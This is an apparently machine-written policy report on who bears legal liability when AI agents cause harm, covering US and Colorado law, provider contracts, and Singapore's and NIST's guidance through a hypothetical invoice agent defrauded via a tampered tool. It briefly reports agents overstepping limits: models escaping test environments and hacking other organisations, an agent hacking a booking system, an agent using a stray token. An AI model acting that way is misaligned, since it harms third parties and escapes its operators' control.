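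Suppose that listing the agent's tools and blocking the converter's internet connection would have cost EUR 1,000 in staff time. With a possible loss of EUR 60,000, those steps are worth taking if they lower the chance of the theft by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Counting the customers' losses would lower that threshold. Juries rarely do this calculation, but the formula shows that failing to find out what the agent can reach is itself the breach when finding out takes little effort and the possible loss is large.

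Ignorance helps a defendant when a reasonable check would not have revealed the danger. If the converter ran on its author's computers, the firm could not have seen the code change. But the customers could then point to the firm's earlier decision to send bank forms to a stranger's computer at all.

| Party | Where ignorance may help | Where failing to find out may be the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | It did not know which tools and keys the firm's agent could reach | It never tested whether its model uses keys it happens to find, or kept the results from agent providers |
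| Agent provider | It had never heard of a tool that the firm added | It supplied the converter without checking new versions, or let the agent connect to any tool |
| Tool author | An honest author did not know that the tool ran beside a payment tool | The author did not check who could publish new versions |
| Registry | It did not know that a listed tool was harmful | It ignored a specific warning |
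| Deployer | A remote tool changed without any sign | It never listed the keys and payment limits that it had issued itself |

A registry would also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for material that other people publish through them.

Causation can be a serious problem for a claim about a missing inventory, because the customers would have to show that a proper inventory would have led somebody to block the connection. An entry reading "converter, turns scans into text" would have looked harmless. Defendants could also blame the thieves, but a foreseeable crime does not normally excuse a careless defendant. After researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a company could hardly call a malicious tool unforeseeable.

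The customers may not need to explain exactly what happened inside the software. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that fact alone. Paying six forged invoices with new account numbers is a less obvious failure, because a human clerk might have done the same.

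### Product liability and agents in the legal sense

As in the EU, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker even if they have no contract with it, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The American rules also generally exclude purely financial losses, so they would help the invoice firm no more than the EU directive does.

A company that supplies a sound component is usually not liable just because somebody else built it into a dangerous product. A model provider would probably rely on this rule. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the rule fits AI agents poorly because it assumes somebody chose the components in advance. If one company's agent selects another company's agent during a task, a court must decide whether the first company "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified. The same problem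 arises when the invoice agent finds the converter by itself.

In agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal. The principal is often liable for wrongs the agent commits within its authority, and an employer is liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Software is not a legal person, so the invoice agent is not an agent in this sense.

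The law can therefore be more lenient towards the firm if it treats the software as a tool rather than an employee. If a clerk carelessly leaked the customers' details, the firm would be liable even if it had done nothing wrong itself. When software leaks them, the customers normally have to prove that the firm was careless in choosing, limiting or supervising it.

Courts could apply the employer's rule to AI agents by analogy. Srinivasan objects that the rule requires a principal who authorised the action, and nobody may have authorised an action that resulted from several companies' systems passing work to one another. The objection is weaker for the invoice agent, because the firm authorised the agent to pay bills and convert documents, even if the firm never approved the particular converter.

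US law also hasn't settled when an AI agent can commit its user to a contract. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint software agents to act for them on online platforms, but it leaves this question open, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The answer would matter if the invoice agent accepted a remote converter's terms of service during a task.

### The defence that AB 316 removes

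Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the resulting law, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

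AB 316 would cover the model provider, the vendor and the invoice firm. The law defines AI as a system with some degree of autonomy that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A converter that follows fixed rules would not meet this definition, but one that uses machine learning to read scans might. This would make little difference to the converter's author, who changed the code himself and could hardly blame the AI.

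Defendants keep these arguments:

- **Causation:** the AI did not cause the harm.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody could reasonably have expected it.
- **Comparative fault:** another person or company was partly to blame.
- **Other defences:** any other defence that the law already allows.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to AB 316 because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The legislature then amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still argue, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

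AB 316 probably changes little in practice. The Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument that the bill prohibits. Its main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered it to pay CAD 812. The committee also noted that claimants in California must still prove every element of their case.

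According to the Senate Rules Committee's analysis, the appropriations committee instead thought that removing a defence might lead more people to sue and win. The Judiciary Committee's view is more convincing, because removing an argument that never worked is unlikely to make defendants lose many more cases. The law may still shorten some lawsuits, and it would stop courts from starting to accept the argument as agents become more independent.

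Cases will be difficult when the prohibited argument resembles a permitted one. A vendor may not argue that its agent decided on its own to pay the forged invoices, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen that the converter's author would turn to theft. In a case like PocketOS, the agent provider could not argue that the agent chose to use the token, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect a token for web domains to give access to a whole account. Courts should examine such arguments about foreseeability closely, because a company that gives an agent wide freedom and then calls its behaviour unforeseeable is close to using the prohibited defence.

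### Why AB 316 does not divide the loss

AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the AI, but existing law still determines how much each of them should pay. The statute preserves their right to present evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault. That wording is useful because a defendant who wants to share the blame must identify a person or organisation rather than software.

California generally follows the same rule of joint and several liability as the EU directive, at least for financial losses. Suppose the retired teacher whose household agent destroyed her files lives in California and spends USD 2,000 to restore them. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the company that makes the converter and 20% to the model provider. Even if the converter company is bankrupt, the teacher can collect the full USD 2,000 from the vendor, which can then recover USD 400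 from the model provider. If each company owed only its own share, she would receive USD 1,400.

On a plain reading, AB 316 takes the defence away from every company that developed, modified or used the AI, though Srinivasan writes that it fails to specify which of several companies loses it. Srinivasan's stronger point is that if nobody recorded what the systems passed to one another, a jury has little basis for choosing 50, 30 and 20% over any other division. AB 316 does not require anyone to keep such records.

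### Mobley v. Workday: a vendor as the employer's agent

A lawsuit about hiring software is testing whether a software vendor can be an employer's agent in the legal sense. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. American discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated the screening of candidates to it. She has not decided whether Workday filled that role or discriminated against anyone.

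In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants with age discrimination claims to sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law because having its headquarters in the state was enough, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

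On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age discrimination group and to refuse the wider groups the applicants want to form. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

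The dispute also shows why records of an AI system's use matter. To belong to the age discrimination group, applicants must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Each customer enables and configures the features itself. Bot Mutiny reports that 112 of the employers named in the applicants' statements had enabled one of the disputed features and almost 500 had not. An applicant could not have known which employers had enabled the features. The missing records might protect Workday even if its software did discriminate against some applicants.

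If the agent theory succeeds, the vendor of the hiring agent would have a strong reason to examine what its product does for each customer. The theory would be harder to apply to the invoice agent. The firm in that case has also delegated work to software, but the theory relies on discrimination laws that mention an employer's agents, and those laws do not cover stolen payments.

### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

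Colorado's Senate Bill 189 sets out how a developer and a deployer share fault, but only for discrimination. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026. It replaced the state's AI Act of 2024, which would have regulated high-risk AI systems but whose main duties had not yet started. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

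The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duties to run a risk management programme and assess a system's impact every year, according to a summary on Mondaq. It mainly requires companies to provide information. The developer of a system that influences important decisions, such as hiring or lending, must tell deployers about its intended uses, known limits and material updates. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. The law would cover the hiring agent, but not the invoice agent as long as it only pays bills.

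In a discrimination lawsuit, the court must determine each developer's and deployer's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Senate Bill 189 does not create a new right to sue. It also does not make each company liable for the full amount, but it leaves in place any existing rule that does.

Some of these rules favor companies that know less. A component's maker is not a developer if somebody builds the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". A converter company would therefore have a reason not to ask what its customers do with its tool. The rule for updates is stricter because a developer must report any change that it knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to affect the system's results.

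That duty would still not cover the altered converter, because copying CVs to a thief does not change the hiring agent's rankings. The update may therefore not be "material" under the bill, although the firm would want to know about it.

Other states are also limiting what deployers can blame on AI. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

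### What providers' terms do

For most companies that use an agent, the contract matters more than any of these laws. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude. Two researchers independently classified the clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and permitted use, then discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

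The documents consistently gave users rights to the code but made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. They differed more in how they protected the provider:

- GitHub made users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions.
- Cursor and Replit required users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's losses from certain claims.
- Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at USD 100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater.
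- OpenAI offered some business customers an indemnity of its own, but not if they had switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

Treude found that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the product. This is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but much less so when the agent carries out fifty steps before anyone looks. Anthropic's terms partly address this difference by covering "Actions" such as operating other software, but the user still bears the risk of those actions.

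Treude studied the standard terms of only nine tools, and large customers can negotiate better ones. If the invoice vendor's contract limited its liability to one year's fees (EUR 3,000), the firm would recover at most 5% of its EUR 60,000, unless a court refused to enforce the limit, for example because of fraud.

In a follow-up study, *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined whether the products let users carry out the checks that the terms demand. They collected 121 items, including the documentation of four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then mapped who must approve what at nine points, from giving the agent a task to putting its code into use. One of these is the merge, when a proposed change becomes part of the shared code.

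The four products handled the merge differently. One barred the agent from merging its own work, and another required a person to step in when the agent was in automatic mode. A third let an agent approve changes below a risk level a person had set. The fourth only advised users to check.

Farrag and Saber found the clearest conflict at Cursor. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates suggestions itself and records the result as an approval. They found no record in any of the documentation they collected that would show the user had carried out the required check. This could hurt a deployer accused of negligence in court. The deployer would want to prove that a person looked at the change, but an approval in the log might show only that the software had approved it.

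Farrag and Saber studied what companies publish and did not observe how programmers work. Claims that something is missing from a large set of documents are also easy to get wrong. Other readers tested eight such claims and refuted five. The finding about the missing record was among the conclusions that remained after the revision.

### Why contracts do not bind the customers

The invoice firm's 3,000 customers never agreed to the vendor's terms, so the EUR 3,000 limit does not apply to them. A clause that makes the firm responsible for everything the agent does would not bind them either, because two companies cannot agree to take away a third party's right to sue. If the customers could prove that the vendor's negligence harmed them, they could claim their full losses.

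An indemnity can still change who finally pays. If the customers won USD 100,000 from the vendor, and the firm had promised to cover such claims, the vendor could demand the money from the firm. The customers would keep the award, but the vendor would have less reason to check its converter because the firm, a smaller company, had agreed to pay for the vendor's mistakes. If the firm went bankrupt, the vendor would bear the loss.

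Colorado's new law limits this practice in discrimination cases. A contract between a developer and a deployer cannot make one pay for the other's own discriminatory acts, though either may buy insurance. There is a good case for extending this rule to other harms, at least where only the company that benefits from the indemnity could have prevented the harm. Banning indemnities outright would go too far, since companies also use them sensibly, for example when a deployer promises to pay for harm caused by tools it added against the vendor's instructions.

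### The federal debate in late 2026

In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems (Stan, 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*). Federal officials then began speaking about liability more often.

In a speech on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that if a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He opposed new laws for now and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies will in effect need detailed logs of who authorised each task, and with what permissions and limits. That is a lot to conclude from one non-binding speech, but a company under investigation would certainly be better off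 with such logs, which would also contain much of an agent's inventory.

Ferguson's comparison of an agent to a tool works when the agent does what somebody told it to do. It works less well in the cases that worry people most, where the agent does something nobody asked for. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Whether he or the agent's maker should pay depends on what each could have expected and prevented, which the comparison does not settle.

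The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, likewise wants to use existing laws against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

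Courts can apply this approach at once and adapt it to new products without waiting for Congress. But it works only if injured people can win, and several experts doubt that they can. The main federal hacking law requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that this makes the law a poor fit for agents. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to the law.

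Members of Congress have proposed several bills:

- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
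- **The AI LEAD Act** would apply product liability to AI systems, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would make a developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage, according to 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). An operator could therefore protect itself by never finding out what its agent could reach. Applying the "should have known" test to both would be better. Even then, the bill would not cover the forged invoices, because the agent paid them without hacking anything. The bill's prospects are uncertain because Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according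 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Trahan's proposal would change the law more deeply. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or protected its system. This is hard while the industry has few settled safety practices to compare a company with. But Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

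Model developers are the hardest to hold liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The invoice fraud shows one such gap. The model provider had no contract with the customers, did not choose the converter and could not see the firm's payment limit. It could argue that its model was a sound component that others had used unwisely, and here it would probably be right. That argument is much weaker if the model itself takes a key that nobody gave it, particularly if the provider's own tests had shown that it might. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for those who host and deploy their models. That is reasonable for harm caused by a model's own behaviour, but strict liability for every tool a customer connects would make the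 provider pay for risks it could not see or control.

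## Singapore's framework and American standards for agents

American courts have few settled safety practices against which to judge an AI company. Two government bodies are trying to write down such practices as voluntary guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a detailed guide for organisations that use agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency that does not regulate companies, is still mostly collecting views.

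### The four parts of Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May, four months after the first version. The update draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is meant for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, including one that buys them from a vendor, as the invoice firm did.

The first part covers assessing an agent's risks in advance and limiting what it can do. The potential severity of a failure depends on what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them, and whether anyone can undo the change. The likelihood of a failure depends on factors such as the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and its exposure to untrusted material. Version 1.5 added another factor, the limited view and control an organisation may have of an agent that an outside company runs.

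In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk by severity, reversibility and how feasible human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Under that method, the invoice agent could probably file bills alone but would need approval to send money to a new bank account.

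The second part is about human accountability. IMDA advises organisations to require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as payments. But people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, so version 1.5 suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take. If a clerk at the invoice firm approved every payment within three seconds, the approvals would offer little protection.

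The third part is technical controls, which include testing the agent's whole workflow, introducing the agent gradually and monitoring it afterwards. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without any MCP servers. In its second phase, it is adding approved servers step by step, starting with one for Figma, a design tool.

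The fourth part covers the people who use agents. They should know what the agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact when it fails. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they don't forget how to do the work themselves. A firm whose staff can no longer process invoices by hand would find it hard to switch off its agent, even after discovering a theft.

### Limits on tools, and a record of agents

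IMDA advises organisations to give agents "only the minimum tools and data access needed" for the task. It prefers access controls to written instructions like those the PocketOS agent broke. But blocking particular tools would not have stopped that agent, because it used an ordinary terminal and a key it had found.

For MCP, the framework recommends a list of trusted servers and a sandbox for any code the agent runs. The list would have kept the invoice agent from connecting to a converter it found by itself. It might not have stopped a harmful update to a converter already on the list, because the recommendation does not mention versions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise approving specific versions, which is stricter and better for this purpose. For a converter on the firm's own machine, a sandbox without internet access would also protect against such an update.

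Version 1.5 also recommends defining which events, such as changes to tools, start a new review. IMDA's January version did not include this. The addition is useful for agents that gain new tools, but the firm would still have to notice that the converter had changed.

Each agent should have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The agent's permissions should be narrow, last only for a set time or session, and never exceed those of the person who grants them. Since version 1.5, IMDA has also recommended that a central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions.

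That central record is the closest thing to an inventory in the framework. The invoice agent's entry could list the finance department as responsible and show that the agent may read the mailbox and send payments of up to EUR 10,000. But the recommendation does not cover tool versions or keys that nobody issued to the agent, such as the token at PocketOS.

### A payroll agent with a spending ceiling

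The framework's closest parallel to the invoice agent is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use and how much it may pay in total. Isolated hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent sees only reference numbers.

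The invoice agent had a limit on each payment but none on the total. Suppose the firm's genuine bills come to EUR 80,000 a month and it sets a monthly ceiling of EUR 88,000. If the six forged invoices arrived after the agent had paid the genuine ones, the remaining EUR 8,000 would not cover even one forgery. If they arrived first, the agent would pay all six and then reach the ceiling before it had paid all the real suppliers, so somebody would probably notice within the month. Invoices vary more than salaries, though, so the firm would need a larger margin, which thieves could exploit.

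To protect the customers, the firm would have to keep the bank details away from the agent and also run the converter inside the isolated hardware, because the converter has to read the forms. Terminal 3 has a commercial interest in this approach, and its case study gives no figures on errors or blocked actions.

IMDA also suggests dividing work among several agents, each with few tools. The invoice firm could use one agent to read bills and another to pay them, which would make it harder for a malicious email to reach the payment tool directly. But if the first agent accepted a forged invoice and passed it on, the second might still pay it, so the firm would have to assess the two agents together. The framework recommends testing agents individually and as a group.

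### How the framework divides duties

IMDA divides the supply chain into model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool providers, deployers and end users. It gives detailed tasks only to groups within the deploying organisation:

- **Leaders** decide what the organisation may use agents for and what data agents may access.
- **Product teams** design, test and monitor the agents.
- **Security teams** set basic protections and look for weaknesses.
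- **Users** follow the rules, attend training and report problems.

A firm of 200 people may not have a product team or a security team, so one or two employees would have to do most of this work, or the firm would have to pay someone else to do it.

The advice about outside companies is also for the deployer, which should use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The deployer should ask suppliers what their agents can do and look for features such as narrowly limited keys and logs of tool calls. If a supplier does not offer these, the deployer should consider an alternative or give the agent less access.

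MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, by default keeps agents built into its suppliers' software from acting outside that software. Even a small firm could adopt this rule without negotiating with its suppliers. But the invoice agent could not work under this rule, because it has to move between the firm's mail, accounts and bank.

The framework does not give model developers or tool providers separate duties. A company that sells a converter might agree by contract to announce new versions, but the author of a free converter usually has no contract with its users. The framework's supply chain does not include registries.

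Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If the invoice firm were in Singapore, its main duty to its customers would come from the Personal Data Protection Act, which requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data, including data that another company processes for them. Customers who suffered a loss directly because of a breach could sue. To recover its own EUR 60,000, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on the law of negligence.

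### NIST's work on agents

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing AI agents, with answers due by 9 March. The answers were meant to shape a broader programme that NIST launched in February. That programme, described in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), consists of voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, work on open protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. Its page, which NIST last updated on 18 February, lists plans and invitations to comment but no finished guidelines.

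The third piece is *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to apply existing identity and permission standards to agents. They ask how an organisation should identify an agent and issue and withdraw its keys, and how it can link each action to the person who authorised it.

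Two of their questions apply directly to agents whose tools change. One is how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The other is whether permissions can change automatically when an agent gets new tools. Data from separate systems may become more sensitive when an agent combines it, and the person using the agent may not be allowed to see the combined answer.

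In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose logging what agents do and tracking where their instructions and data come from, but they do not ask for an inventory of tools. For the invoice agent, such records could show that an outside email led to a payment, but not that the converter had copied a file. The project would at first cover only agents used within businesses and would exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

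The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The project should eventually produce a practice guide, with examples that NIST has built from commercial products in its laboratories.

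NIST published two related documents in November. One is a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them (NIST, 2026), open for comment until 18 December. The other, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), reports on a May workshop about AI incidents that had more than 400 participants. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

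The Singapore framework and the concept paper would leave the invoice firm in these positions:

| Duty | Singapore's framework | NIST's concept paper | Result for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The deployer keeps a central record of agents and their permissions | Proposes identities and logs for agents, but no list of tools | The firm knows what access it granted; it may miss stray keys and new versions of the converter |
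| Risk assessment | The deployer assesses the agent before use and again after changes, including changes to tools | Asks how permissions should change when an agent gains tools | The firm reviews a newly added converter; a silent update starts no review |
| Liability | The deployer stays accountable and uses contracts to settle its suppliers' obligations | Proposes records that link actions to people | Neither document determines who bears the loss of EUR 60,000, though good records could help the firm prove a claim |

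### The case for and against voluntary guidance

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that its publisher can correct it quickly. Singapore revised its framework within four months, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will start more than six years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes Singapore's approach as setting guardrails while leaving "space for innovation".

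GovTech's experience shows why room to learn is useful. Its first system for connecting agents to approved MCP servers required developers to set up complex isolated environments on their own machines. GovTech later replaced these with the sandboxes built into the coding tools, where available. A law requiring the first setup would have made that improvement harder.

But voluntary guidance can also be slow. Nine months after publishing its concept paper, NIST was still working towards a project description. The delay is understandable, because building and testing examples takes longer than writing advice, but companies are deploying agents in the meantime.

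Voluntary guidance can also affect companies' legal duties. A customer can write it into a contract, and a court deciding a negligence case can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If the invoice firm's customers sued in California, the court would probably give more weight to a finished NIST guide than to Singapore's framework.

The main objection is that compliance is voluntary, and careless organisations are the least likely to read a 53-page guide. Version 1.5 provides some evidence of uptake in 15 case studies from companies and public bodies, including Google, Tencent and the Singaporean bank OCBC. These show that the recommended measures are practical for at least some organisations, but not how many others use them, and several of the companies sell the kind of agent they describe. The case studies also do not show that the framework caused the measures,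 since GovTech began its gradual rollout in October 2025, three months before the first version appeared.

A more serious weakness is that the guidance hardly reaches tool authors, who can prevent some harms more easily than any deployer can. Deployers could pressure commercial authors by refusing tools that change without notice, but that would have little effect on a volunteer who earns nothing from the tool, and none on an author who intends to steal.

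The argument for leaving room to learn is strong for sandboxes and testing methods, which are still changing quickly. It is much weaker for a record of which agents an organisation runs and what they may do. An organisation needs that record whichever tools it uses, and keeping it would not prevent the organisation from trying new tools.

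## Proposals for dividing the duties

Singapore's framework and NIST's plans leave most of the work to the deployer. Other proposals would move some of it to the vendor, the model provider or a public body, or would limit what agents can do. Most of these proposals rely on one of four arguments about who should be responsible.

### Cost, control, profit and the ability to pay

The argument from cost is that the duty should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. It assumes that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, and that a party that must pay for harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses this kind of economic reasoning but notes that harm from an agent often depends on how careful several parties are.

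Suppose the invoice agent's vendor has 500 customers, and each would need EUR 1,000 of staff time to block the converter's internet connection, or EUR 500,000 in total. If the vendor could build the same block into the agent for EUR 20,000, or EUR 40 per customer, the vendor should do it, even though the data belongs to the customers. Customers should take some other precautions themselves, such as searching their own computers for forgotten keys, because only they can do so easily.

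The argument from control is based on the assumptions that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not change, and that each party can change only its own choices. Burgess (2026) develops this idea in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* using Promise Theory, a method for analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. In Promise Theory, nobody can make a promise on another's behalf, and anyone who receives an offer can decline it. The language model's tool call is only a proposal, which the agent's software can carry out or reject. Burgess holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible because the owner decided to run that software.

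But the freedom to decline is of little use without a reason to decline. Burgess would have the agent reject false results from its tools, but the altered converter returned a correct text every time. Reed and colleagues deal with such cases better because they consider what a party knew as well as what it controlled. Burgess accepts that complicated cases will probably end in a compromise between several parties.

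Under the argument from profit, a company that keeps the gains from a risky activity but leaves the losses to others will do too much of it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. Few courts would call this negligent, although it increases the risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any accident regardless of fault, and so would weigh the view against the added risk. The same reasoning can also count against strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than its developers, so a developer that pays for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit may do too little.

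The last argument is that a right to compensation is useless against someone with no money, so the duty to pay should go to a party with assets or insurance. It also affects safety. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with USD 5 billion in assets whose model might cause a USD 200 billion disaster. Without precautions the chance is 2%, and the developer can choose between three sets of safety measures. If it must pay regardless of fault, it can lose at most its USD 5 billion, which gives these expected losses:

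| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss, plus cost | Society's expected loss, plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | USD 10 million | 1% | USD 60 million | USD 2.01 billion |
| Advanced | USD 50 million | 0.5% | USD 75 million | USD 1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | USD 200 million | 0.1% | USD 205 million | USD 0.4 billion |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but the basic ones are cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule because a developer that takes enough care then owes nothing. If a court considered the advanced measures sufficient, the developer would save money by adopting them, since USD 50 million is less than USD 60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive measures, the developer would save money by choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps less than Ramakrishnan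 suggests, at least if the developer cares only about money. A small agent vendor faces the same problem with much smaller sums, and an insurer that charged more for riskier agents could partly correct it.

For the invoice agent, the four arguments give these answers:

| Argument | Converter supplied with the agent | Converter added by an employee | Converter found by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
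| Cost | Vendor | Firm for checking it, vendor for isolating every new tool | Vendor, by limiting discovery |
| Control | Vendor | Firm | Disputed, since the vendor built the discovery feature and the firm chose to use it |
| Profit | Vendor and firm | Vendor and firm | Vendor and firm |
| Ability to pay | Vendor or model provider | Vendor or model provider | Vendor or model provider |

All four proposals can support making the vendor responsible for a converter it supplied. They disagree most about the converter's author, who controlled it but probably had no money, and the model provider, which has money but did not control the converter.

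### Full responsibility for the operator

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay on an online forum, proposes that whoever deploys an AI model be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. If an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. The essay argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm is liable for all of it, because that party then invests in safety instead of paperwork to show it was not at fault.

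In the essay's examples, whoever runs the model is responsible for it. Anthropic would be responsible for a copy of Claude that it runs on Google's hardware, and private individuals would be responsible for an open model on their own computers. If the invoice agent uses the model provider's online service, the provider would apparently have to pay for the six forged invoices. Burgess would instead hold the invoice firm responsible, as the agent's owner. Lawmakers who made "the operator" responsible would have to specify whether they meant the company running the model or the agent's owner.

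The rule also covers only what the AI does. The agent paid the forged invoices, but ordinary code in the converter copied the customers' bank details, so the customers might get nothing under the rule.

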